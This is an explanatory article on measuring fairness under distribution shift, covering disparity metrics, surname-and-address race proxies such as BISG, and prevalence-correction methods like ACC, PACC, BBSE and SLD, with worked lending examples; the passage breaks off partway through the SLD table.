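# Distribution shift in fairness evaluation: estimating group prevalence when populations change

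## What a fairness audit measures and how populations change

A fairness audit compares how an automated system treats different groups of people. For example, a bank might use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to grant or deny loans. The bank wants to know whether it accepts Black and white applicants at similar rates, but it does not record anyone's race. It does have an older survey in which some customers stated theirs. It can use the survey and the new applications to estimate the gap in acceptance rates if the people who answered resemble the people who now apply, but often they do not. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between datasets distribution shift. An audit that ignores it can report a gap that has since closed or miss one that has opened.

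*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a bank like this one, and the notation below closely follows that paper's. The features, X, are what the bank knows about an applicant apart from group: income, past debts and length of employment. The sensitive attribute, S, defines the groups, with S = 1 for one group and S = 0 for the other. The true outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The classifier's decision, Ŷ, is 1 to grant the loan and 0 to deny it.

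### Three ways to compare two groups

Suppose that 5,000 people apply for loans and that, unusually, we know each applicant's group and whether they would repay. In both groups, the classifier accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group S = 1 | Group S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 3,000 |
| Accepted | 500 | 2,600 |
| Accepted and would repay | 400 | 2,400 |

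Demographic disparity is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

In this example, the measure is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15. It ranges from −1 to +1. A negative value means group S = 0 has an advantage, and zero means demographic parity. With more than two groups, an auditor can instead use the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

Equalized odds brings in the true outcome. It holds when two differences are both zero, one among the people who would repay and one among the people who would not:

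Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 0 | S = 1, Y = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 0 | S = 0, Y = 0)

The bank's classifier meets this standard exactly, since it accepts 80% of good borrowers and rejects 80% of bad ones in either group.

Predictive parity turns the condition around. It starts from the people whom the classifier accepted and compares how many of them repay:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = 1, Ŷ = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | S = 0, Ŷ = 1)

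In the example, 400 of 500 accepted applicants repay in one group and 2,400 of 2,600 in the other, so the difference is 0.80 − 0.92 = −0.12. A stricter version also compares the share of rejected applicants in each group who would have defaulted, Pr(Y = 0 | S = s, Ŷ = 0).

The classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two tests, because half of one group would repay, compared with three quarters of the other. Whether it is fair depends on which measure the auditor chooses. An auditor can compute demographic disparity from group membership and decisions alone. The other two measures also require true outcomes, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. For this reason, Fabris and colleagues confine their experiments to demographic disparity.

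### Three data sets, and why one of them is small

In a real audit nobody has the full table. The information sits in three separate collections, which may hold different people from different years.

The classifier training set, which the bank used to build the classifier, is usually large and holds features and true outcomes, (X, Y), for past borrowers. The auxiliary set holds features and group membership, (X, S), for a small number of people, and is the only set that records group membership. The target set holds the features of the people on whom the bank wants to measure fairness, such as this year's applicants. Because the classifier uses only features, the bank can run it on the auxiliary and target sets to get everyone's decision, but it doesn't know S for the people in the target set.

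An auxiliary set can come from interviews, an optional customer survey, or data gathered for another purpose. Fabris and colleagues mention an internal audit of a wellness recommendation app. Its developers collected no sensitive attributes in production, to keep as little personal data as possible, but they could use an earlier data set that included them.

The auxiliary set tends to be small partly because of privacy law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special category" data by default (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining special category data*), with exceptions that include explicit consent and substantial public interest. Privacy Track's *Article 9* lists race, ethnic origin, religion and health among the categories, but not sex, so a European bank faces a higher barrier when auditing for race than for sex.

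The EU loosened these rules for bias checks in 2026. Its AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July, extends that permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys its classifier from a vendor can now rely on this permission. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the processing must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the task, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The regulation doesn't require organisations to look for bias. It will probably lead to more small, temporary samples of this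 data rather than a standing record of every customer's race. A separate reform of EU data rules was still under negotiation in the autumn. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October.

In the United States, the rules on collecting group data vary by industry, "from mandatory to forbidden" (Fabris and colleagues). The federal changes of 2026 instead concern liability for discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which target practices that look neutral but burden one group more than another (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump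 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against that change on 29 October. None of these changes forbids lenders to ask about race, but a lender that faces less legal risk from unequal results has less reason to measure them.

Companies also avoid asking for demographic information where the law allows it, because they try to keep little personal data and fear bad press. Customers may not want to answer either. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were significantly less comfortable than white patients. People from groups that a service has treated badly may suspect that their answer will count against them. Clearly explaining what the data are for can raise response rates, but the people who answer are still a self-selected group.

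### Where the changes come from

The processes behind data about people are nonstationary, meaning that their probabilities change over time or between places, so old group data may no longer be accurate. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that if these processes were stationary, estimating a share would be trivial, because one could report the share in the old sample again.

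Some population changes are seasonal. A lender may see more applications from shop workers before Christmas and from students in September, which changes the mix of groups among its applicants. Other changes come from using a classifier in a new place, as when a bank trains one on applicants in one city and then opens branches in another. Populations also change when people take up new kinds of work or start paying for things differently.

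Other changes are responses to the system itself. Applicants who learn that the bank favours low credit card balances will pay theirs down before they apply, which makes a low balance less informative. People who expect a refusal may stop applying, so the bank's next round of data comes only from those who still apply. If the bank retrains on that data, the classifier's past decisions shape its future ones, which researchers call a feedback loop.

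Unequal response to demographic surveys is another source of shift, though the applicants themselves may not have changed. If members of one group answer less often, the auxiliary set underrepresents them. Willingness to answer may also depend on the combination of group and expected decision, since people who belong to a poorly treated group and also expect a refusal have the most to fear from the question.

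### Kinds of shift

Each of the causes above can shift the data in several ways, and a correction that works for one kind of shift can fail for another. González and colleagues classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, C denotes the class whose share the auditor wants to know, which may be group membership, S, or the true outcome, Y, depending on the audit.

Under prior probability shift, also called label shift or target shift, the class shares, Pr(C), change while the distribution of features within each class, Pr(X | C), stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in January than in September, but flu produces the same symptoms in both months. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 5% of all patients have flu in September, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.30. If 30% have flu in January, that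 probability rises to 0.77. A classifier that learned its probabilities in September will therefore underestimate how likely flu is in January patients with a fever.

In covariate shift, the reverse case, the distribution of the features, Pr(X), changes while the probability of each class given the features, Pr(C | X), does not. González and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks the share of favourable posts about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a post to 280 characters. Posts grew longer, but a long post was as likely to be favourable as before.

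Under concept shift, the meaning of the class changes, and so Pr(C | X) changes. If a school raises its pass mark from 50 to 60, some passes become fails even though the exam papers are the same. No method can anticipate an arbitrary change like this from unlabelled data, and González and colleagues know of no method for estimating class shares that handles concept shift, so somebody has to supply fresh examples with the new labels.

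Sample selection bias arises when a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on something related to what the auditor wants to measure. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it lent to. It chose them because they looked most likely to repay, so their repayment rate overstates how likely applicants as a whole are to repay.

A change in a group's share is prior probability shift only if the distribution of features within each group, Pr(X | C), stays fixed. Suppose the proportion of women among applicants rises because the bank has opened a branch beside a university. The additional women are young and have short credit histories, so the typical features of female applicants have changed too, and the condition fails. González and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to fulfil or verify in practice.

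### A changed disparity or a wrong estimate

When an audit's figure differs from last year's, either the true disparity has changed or only the estimate has become wrong. These two cases are easy to confuse because the auditor sees only one number either way.

The true demographic disparity among the 5,000 applicants in the earlier example was −0.15. Suppose that a year later the local economy has improved and 60% of group S = 1 would repay, up from 50%. The classifier still accepts 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, so it now accepts 56% of that group, and the disparity has shrunk to −0.09. Because the disparity itself has changed, last year's estimate is out of date, though it was correct when the bank made it.

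Now suppose instead that the applicants have not changed, but the bank measures the disparity from a voluntary survey. Rejected members of group S = 1 are half as likely to answer as everyone else. Among respondents, the group's acceptance rate is 67%, compared with 65% for the other group. The measured disparity is therefore about +0.02, while the true disparity is still −0.15. A bank that relied on the survey would wrongly conclude that it slightly favours group S = 1.

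A real change in the population may require a new classifier or lending policy, whereas a skewed survey requires only a better estimate. Fabris and colleagues test both cases. In one series of experiments, they alter the target set so that the true disparity moves away from its value in the auxiliary set. In another, they distort only the auxiliary set.

Two prevalences, or shares, can change in a population. Group prevalence, Pr(S = s), is the share of people who belong to a group, which is 20% of applicants for group S = 1 in the example. The outcome rate, Pr(Y = 1 | S = s), is the share within a group who have the positive true outcome, which is 50% for group S = 1 and 75% for group S = 0. Either can change without the other. If group S = 1 grows from 1,000 to 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants and nothing changes within either group, the acceptance rates remain 50% and 65% and the disparity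 remains −0.15. But the group's share of accepted applicants rises from 16% to 34%, and a bank that does not record race has to estimate that share. A change in an outcome rate, by contrast, can change the disparity, as it did when the economy improved.

The prevalence an auditor has to estimate depends on which data are missing. A bank that does not know its applicants' groups needs the prevalence of each group. Prior probability shift then means that the groups' shares change while the distribution of features within each group does not. A bank that knows the groups but must wait years to see who repays needs the outcome rate of each group. In that case, prior probability shift means that the share of people in a group who would repay changes, while the distribution of features among the group's good borrowers, and among its bad ones, stays the same. Both banks need a share rather than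 a prediction for each individual, and methods called quantifiers estimate such shares directly.

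## Why counting predicted group labels fails when the group mix changes

A bank that does not record its applicants' race can guess it from proxies, features that correlate with group membership. In the United States these are usually surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) write in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting race for non-mortgage credit, so proxies became the practical tool for fair-lending checks. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have also begun to consider them. The auditor then typically counts the guesses as if people had reported their own race.

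### Counting labels and averaging probabilities

To make the guesses, the bank trains a second classifier on the auxiliary set, here called the group classifier to keep it apart from the one that grants loans. It can give person i a label, k(xᵢ), which is 1 for group S = 1 and 0 for group S = 0. It can also give a probability, π(xᵢ), that the person belongs to group S = 1. Classify and count (CC) estimates the group's prevalence among n people as the share with the label 1:

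CC = (1/n) Σ k(xᵢ)

Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) averages the probabilities instead:

PCC = (1/n) Σ π(xᵢ)

If three applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the cut-off for a label is 0.5, CC gives 0.67 and PCC gives 0.60.

Fairness auditors have used both methods under other names. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, study two ways to estimate a group's acceptance rate. The threshold estimator labels people whose probability exceeds a cut-off and computes the acceptance rate among those with the label. The weighted estimator counts every applicant towards the group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it. With ŷᵢ as the decision on applicant i, the two estimators are:

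Threshold: Σ k(xᵢ)ŷᵢ / Σ k(xᵢ)

Weighted: Σ π(xᵢ)ŷᵢ / Σ π(xᵢ)

The numerator of the threshold estimator is the CC estimate for accepted applicants multiplied by their number, and the denominator is the CC estimate for all applicants multiplied by their number. The bank knows how many people applied and how many it accepted, so it uses CC to estimate only the two prevalences. Fabris and colleagues prove that the same holds for the weighted estimator and PCC.

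### Why proxies overstated disparities in lending

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race in a discrimination case against the car-loan lender Ally. The case ended in a $98 million fine. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities, and later comparisons with people's known race suggested that it often did. Chen and colleagues investigated the cause of this error.

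They give the example of a town with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who has only addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and so measures a gap of 100 points. The labels give the right total for each group, 100 people, but they put the advantaged group's share of approved applicants at 100% instead of 70%.

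The weighted estimator gets this case right. It counts each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one, which gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%. It fails when the lender approves neighbours from different groups at different rates. Suppose the lender approves 70% of advantaged applicants and 80% of disadvantaged ones in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the threshold estimator gives 46 and the weighted estimator about 18.

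For large samples, Chen and colleagues derive the weighted estimator's error in the acceptance rate of group s:

Error = −E[Cov(1(S = s), Ŷ | X)] / Pr(S = s)

Here 1(S = s) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. When members are accepted more often than other people with the same features, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If the decision depends only on features that the group classifier also uses, the covariance and the error are both zero. A bank auditing its own loan classifier can meet this condition because it has all of that classifier's inputs.

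Chen and colleagues also tested the estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with self-reported race for comparison. The public records omit names, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area, as the proxy. The threshold estimator overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the error and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

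Predicted labels can also understate a disparity. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove that within a single area, giving everyone the more likely label pulls the measured gap towards zero, provided that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. The mislabelled people bring each group's average closer to the other's. Income differences between areas can outweigh this effect, so the net error varies from group to group. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register, with typical car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by predicted race. For Hispanic voters, the predicted labels understated the gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

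Chen and colleagues derive their results assuming that the proxy's probabilities are correct for the population being audited. That assumption also fails when group shares change.

### How the error of CC depends on prevalence

Let t be the group classifier's true positive rate, the share of group S = 1 that it labels correctly. Let f be its false positive rate, the share of group S = 0 that it wrongly labels S = 1. If the true prevalence of group S = 1 is p, the expected count, as a share of everyone, is:

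CC = pt + (1 − p)f

Subtracting p gives the error:

CC − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

The first term is the share of people wrongly added to the group, and the second is the share wrongly left out. Unless the classifier is perfect, the two cancel at only one prevalence, p = f / (1 − t + f). Under prior probability shift, t and f stay the same because they depend only on the features of people within each group. The prevalence changes, so errors that cancelled before the shift no longer cancel after it.

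Suppose that t = 0.80 and f = 0.10, and that group S = 1 makes up 40% of the auxiliary set but only 15% of the target set. Among 1,000 people in the auxiliary set, the classifier finds 320 of the 400 members and wrongly adds 60 others, for a count of 380. Among 1,000 people in the target set, it finds 120 of the 150 members and wrongly adds 85 others, for a count of 205. The CC estimate is therefore 5% too low in the auxiliary set and about 37% too high in the target set.

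| | Auxiliary set | Target set |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| CC | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| PCC | 0.400 | 0.275 |

With these error rates, CC is exact only when the prevalence is one third. It also understates any change in prevalence, because its estimate moves by only 70% (t − f) of the true change. A bank that tracked the group's share with CC would see a fall of 17.5 points when the real fall was 25.

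Tuning the group classifier until its mistakes cancel on the auxiliary set does not solve the problem. With t = 0.80 and f = 0.133, CC would give the correct prevalence of 0.40 on the auxiliary set. On the target set it would give 0.233, which is further from the truth than the estimate before tuning. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, analysed classifiers tuned in this way and found that uncorrected counting can work in principle if the prevalence is the same, or nearly the same, in both datasets, but in that case the auditor does not need a classifier.

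### Why averaging probabilities can be worse

In the example, PCC is exact on the auxiliary set but further off than CC on the target set, even though it keeps the uncertainty that is lost in predicted labels.

The figure of 0.275 can be reproduced with a group classifier that produces only two probabilities, one for people it labels S = 1 and one for everyone else. In the auxiliary set, 320 of the 380 people labeled S = 1 belong to the group, so their probability is 0.842. Of the other 620 people, 80 belong to the group, so their probability is 0.129. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 84.2% of the people given a probability of 0.842 belong to the group. In the target set, the classifier gives 0.842 to 205 people and 0.129 to 795, for an average of 0.275.

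Both probabilities are now too high. Only 120 of the 205 people with the label (58.5%) are members, and only 30 of the 795 people without it (3.8%) are. Averaging these correct values over all 1,000 people would give 0.15, but the bank cannot observe them without knowing who belongs to the group.

Bayes' rule shows what has changed. In terms of odds, the probability of membership divided by the probability of non-membership, it reads:

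Odds of S = 1 given x = [Pr(x | S = 1) / Pr(x | S = 0)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The first factor measures how much more common the features are inside the group than outside it. For people with the label, it is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 in both datasets. The second factor depends only on prevalence, and it falls from 0.67 to 0.18. The odds that a person with the label belongs to the group therefore drop from 5.3 to 1.4. A group classifier trained on the auxiliary set builds the old second factor into every probability it produces. González and colleagues note that this is why a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples that differ by prior probability shift.

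PCC's error depends on how well the features predict group membership, and there would be no error if they predicted it perfectly. If the features carried no information about group, the classifier would give everyone a probability of 0.40, and PCC would return 0.40 for any target set. In the example, PCC's estimate changes by half as much as the true prevalence. The auditor can measure t and f on the auxiliary set, and corrected estimators use them to undo the error.

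### Guessing race from surname and address

The standard tool for inferring race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It returns a probability for each racial group in three steps:

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table to find the share of its holders who belong to each race, Pr(r | surname).
2. Look up the racial make-up of the person's census tract or block, Pr(r | place).
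3. For each race, multiply the two shares and divide by the race's national share, Pr(r). Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), compared with about 19% of the whole population. If we treat everyone else as a single group, a Garcia has a 70% probability of being Hispanic in a tract that is 5% Hispanic and a 98% probability in a tract that is half Hispanic.

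The third step replaces the national prevalence with the local one, so BISG already adjusts for differences in group shares between places. The adjustment is valid if people of the same race have the same mix of surnames everywhere, which is the prior probability shift condition applied to places. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails. BISG treats Asian Americans as one group, but Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames and live in different areas.

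BISG does not adjust for changes since the census that supplied its tables. If the tract's Hispanic share has grown from 5% to 15%, a resident named Garcia should have an 89% probability of being Hispanic, but BISG still returns 70%. The error is proportionally larger for people with rare surnames. The surname table lists only names with at least 100 holders, which cover about 90% of the population. For everyone else, BISG uses only the tract's make-up and would return 5% instead of 15%.

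The tables can be old when auditors use them. The surname data from the 2020 census came out in April 2026, so before then analysts had to use older tables. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) used the one from 2010. The mix of surnames changed a good deal between 2010 and 2020, and all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the 1,000 most common were predominantly Asian. *STRATA* (2025) lists reliance on static census distributions among BISG's key limitations. Even a new table contains the census's errors, including undercounts of minority groups, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out.

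Researchers still use BISG labels to follow groups over several years. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* covers 2016 to 2022 and assigns each borrower to the group with the highest BISG probability. If a group's share of borrowers changed over those years, the proportion of people wrongly labelled as members changed too. Part of any trend in the group's debt could then come from this change in labelling errors.

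### What recent validation studies found

Some southern states ask voters to state their race when they register, so researchers can check BISG's predictions against the answers. Chasalow and colleagues did this for Florida and found that labelling each voter with the most probable race and counting the labels overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. PCC can therefore be much more accurate than CC when its probabilities suit the population, although it was less accurate in the example above, where the probabilities were out of date.

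Errors are larger in individual tracts than statewide, because a surplus in one tract offsets a shortfall in another in the statewide total. Dasanaike and Imai drew a million voters each from North Carolina and Florida. In each tract, they compared each group's average BISG probability with its true share. The difference is PCC's error for the tract, and the table gives its average size in percentage points.

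| Group | North Carolina, all voters | North Carolina, unlisted surnames | Florida, all voters | Florida, unlisted surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.2 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Black | 7.9 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Hispanic | 4.5 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Asian | 1.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The errors for Asian voters are small in absolute terms but large relative to the group, which makes up only about 2% of the sample. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, likewise found that BISG's errors for small groups are consistently large relative to the groups' size. Counting labels adds to this problem. Under the CC formula with t = 0.80 and f = 0.10, a group that makes up 2% of the population would appear to make up 11%, because most people given its label would belong to other groups.

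The share of voters with unlisted surnames also varies by group. In the two states, it is 16% to 18% for Asian voters, 10% to 12% for Hispanic voters, and 6% to 11% for white voters. Among voters with unlisted surnames, BISG was least accurate for white people in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic people in the richest. This is a particular problem for a lending audit because income also affects who gets a loan.

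Dasanaike and Imai reduced these errors with a model that predicts race from a person's full name. They trained it on voters in four other southern states, where Hispanic voters form a smaller part of the electorate than in Florida. Here too, the change in group shares limited the gains for Florida's Hispanic voters.

These comparisons cover different places at roughly the same time, so they do not show how much error comes from the age of the tables alone. Comparing the Census Bureau's successive surname tables would not isolate that error either. The bureau revised its methods for both the 2010 and 2020 editions (*Last Name Data From the 2020 Census*), so some differences between the tables may not reflect real changes in the population.

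Marriage causes another error, which differs by sex and age. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) examined more than 38 million voters in six states with a version of BISG that also uses first names. The method correctly labelled 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men, and 79% of Hispanic women and 86% of Hispanic men. Among Hispanic voters, the gap between men and women was 2.5 points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50.

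Many of the mislabelled women had taken the surname of a husband of another race. North Carolina's records made it possible to test this explanation because they preserve voters' earlier names. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, the method labelled 11% correctly using their current surname and 51% using their earlier one.

Intermarriage is more common among younger and US-born women, so Dasanaike expects the resulting bias to grow as these women make up more of the electorate. Updating the group shares would not remove this bias, because marriage changes the mix of surnames within each group.

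## Methods that correct a prevalence estimate

An auditor who has measured the group classifier's true and false positive rates, t and f, can solve the equation CC = pt + (1 − p)f for the true prevalence, p. Epidemiologists knew this solution by the 1960s, when they needed to compare a screening test with a more reliable one, as Tasche notes in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017). Later methods also use the classifier's probabilities. All these methods assume prior probability shift, which means that only the groups' shares differ between the auxiliary set and the target set.

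### Adjusting the count

Adjusted classify and count (ACC) takes the CC estimate for the target set and the two error rates from the auxiliary set, and returns a prevalence:

ACC = (CC − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, the classifier has t = 0.80 and f = 0.10. The group makes up 15% of the target set, but CC gives 0.205. The correction recovers the true share:

(0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15

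The subtraction removes the labels that the classifier would assign even if the target set contained no group members. The division then scales the result up, because CC changes by only 70% of any true change in prevalence.

The auditor must not measure t and f on the people used to train the classifier, since the classifier will look more accurate on them than on anyone else. Fabris and colleagues therefore use cross-validation. They split the auxiliary set into several parts, train the classifier on all but one, and use it to label the people in the remaining part. They repeat this until everyone has a label from a classifier that was not trained on them. If the bank skipped this step and measured t = 0.90 and f = 0.05 on the training data, ACC would give 0.18 instead of 0.15.

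*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that t and f carry over to the target set under prior probability shift. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) notes that ACC needs only a weaker assumption, because the features may change within each group as long as t and f do not. For example, if a new branch beside a university brings in young women with short credit histories, ACC still works if the classifier recognises them as women as often as it recognised the bank's older female customers.

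ACC fails without warning when the classifier's error rates differ between the auxiliary and target sets. Suppose the classifier recognises only 60% of the group's members in the target set, but the bank still uses t = 0.80 from the auxiliary set. CC falls to 0.175 and ACC gives 0.107, a plausible figure that is almost a third too low. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen on a recruiting platform. The platform measures the error rates on its users in general, but a recruiter's search returns mostly people who suit the job, whose features differ from those of other members of the same groups.

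### Adjusting the average probability

Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) applies the same correction to PCC. In place of t, it uses the average probability that the classifier gives to members of the group, and in place of f, the average it gives to everyone else. In the example these averages are 0.699 and 0.200, and PCC is 0.275:

(0.275 − 0.200) / (0.699 − 0.200) = 0.15

PACC and ACC agree here because the example's classifier produces only two probabilities, so averaging them gives no more information than counting labels. Most real classifiers produce many probabilities, so PACC can use the difference between a person with a probability of 0.55 and one with 0.95, whereas ACC would count both the same way.

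Vaz and colleagues show that both methods are cases of what they call the ratio estimator. Let g(x) be any number computed from a person's features. The estimator uses its average in the target set and its averages among members and non-members in the auxiliary set:

(target average − non-member average) / (member average − non-member average)

This method is called ACC when g(x) is the label and PACC when g(x) is the probability. The formula does not require g(x) to be a correct probability. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 where it should give 0.842 and 0.129. The PCC estimate becomes 0.2345, and the averages for members and non-members become 0.77 and 0.14. The correction still gives 0.15, because the overconfidence affects all three averages in the same way.

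### More than two groups

With several groups, the auditor needs to know how often the classifier gives each label to members of each group. Suppose that there are three groups, A, B and C, with the following rates in the auxiliary set:

| | Members of A | Members of B | Members of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Labelled B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Labelled C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

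In the target set, the classifier labels 45% of people A, 30% B and 25% C. If a, b and c are the true shares, then:

0.80a + 0.10b + 0.10c = 0.45

0.10a + 0.70b + 0.20c = 0.30

0.10a + 0.20b + 0.70c = 0.25

The solution is a = 0.50, b = 0.30 and c = 0.20. In matrix notation, the equations are c = Mp and the estimate is p = M⁻¹c, where M is the table of rates, c is the vector of label shares and p is the vector of true shares.

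Running ACC three times, once for each group against everyone else, and rescaling the answers to add up to 1 breaks the assumption behind the correction. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024) explain in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* that "everyone else" is a mixture whose make-up can change. In the table, the classifier wrongly labels 10% of A but 20% of C as B, so the false positive rate for B depends on how many of the others belong to C. Suppose that A and C make up 50% and 20% of the auxiliary set, but 20% and 50% of the target set, while B stays at 30%. ACC for B against the rest would estimate B's share at 35% before rescaling. An audit of several racial groups therefore needs the full set of equations.

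### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues reached the same equations from a different problem. They imagine a hospital that trains a program to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the program detects it in 5% of patients. The hospital wants to know the real rate and have a program that works at that rate.

Their method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), first estimates how much more or less common each class has become. It uses the share of the auxiliary set that has each combination of label and true class. In the two-group example, these shares are 0.32 and 0.08 for members with and without the label, and 0.06 and 0.54 for non-members. If w₁ and w₀ are the new shares of members and non-members divided by the old ones, then:

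0.32w₁ + 0.06w₀ = 0.205

0.08w₁ + 0.54w₀ = 0.795

This gives w₁ = 0.375 and w₀ = 1.417. Multiplying w₁ by the old prevalence of 0.40 gives 0.15, the same estimate as ACC. The hospital would use the weights to retrain its program on the old cases, so that each class counts in proportion to how common it is now. A fairness auditor can use the prevalence estimate and skip the retraining. Moreo and colleagues treat BBSE with labels as the same method as ACC, and BBSE with probabilities as the same method as PACC. Lipton and colleagues learned of the epidemiologists' work only after submitting their paper.

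Their analysis shows that the equations need every group in the target set to appear in the auxiliary set too. If nobody from a small minority answered the survey, the method has no column for that group and will spread its members across the others. The matrix must also be invertible, which means that the mix of labels the classifier gives one group cannot match the mix it gives another group or a blend of the others. A group that makes up 2% of the auxiliary set may never be the most probable guess for anyone, so nobody receives its label and the equations have no unique solution. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities in place of labels, since the group's members may still get a higher probability of belonging to it than other people do, even if that probability never exceeds a half. If that fails, the auditor can merge groups that the classifier cannot tell apart, but will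 not learn their separate shares.

When the matrix is close to having no inverse, their algorithm sets all the weights to 1, which leaves the estimate uncorrected. The reasoning is that a slightly biased estimate is better than a very unstable one.

### Updating the probabilities

ACC and PACC correct a total, whereas SLD corrects each person's probability and then averages the results. SLD is named after Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, who described it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). They had in mind classifiers whose training data have the wrong class shares, as in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to recruit.

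The bank knows neither the new prevalence nor the correct probabilities, so SLD starts with a guess at the prevalence and alternates between two calculations. It uses Bayes' rule to replace the old prevalence in the classifier's probabilities with the current estimate, then averages the adjusted probabilities to get the next estimate.

Let p₀ be the prevalence in the auxiliary set, pₖ the current estimate for the target set, and π(x) the classifier's original probability. The first formula updates every person's probability:

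πₖ(x) = aπ(x) / [aπ(x) + b(1 − π(x))], where a = pₖ / p₀ and b = (1 − pₖ) / (1 − p₀)

The second updates the prevalence:

pₖ₊₁ = (1/n) Σ πₖ(xᵢ)

The auditor repeats both until the estimate stops moving. In the example, SLD starts from the old prevalence of 0.400:

| Round | Current prevalence | Probability with the label | Probability without it | New prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.842 | 0.129 | 0.275 |
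| 2 | 0.275 | 0.752 | 0.078 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.688 | 0.058 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.589 | 0.038 | 0.151 |

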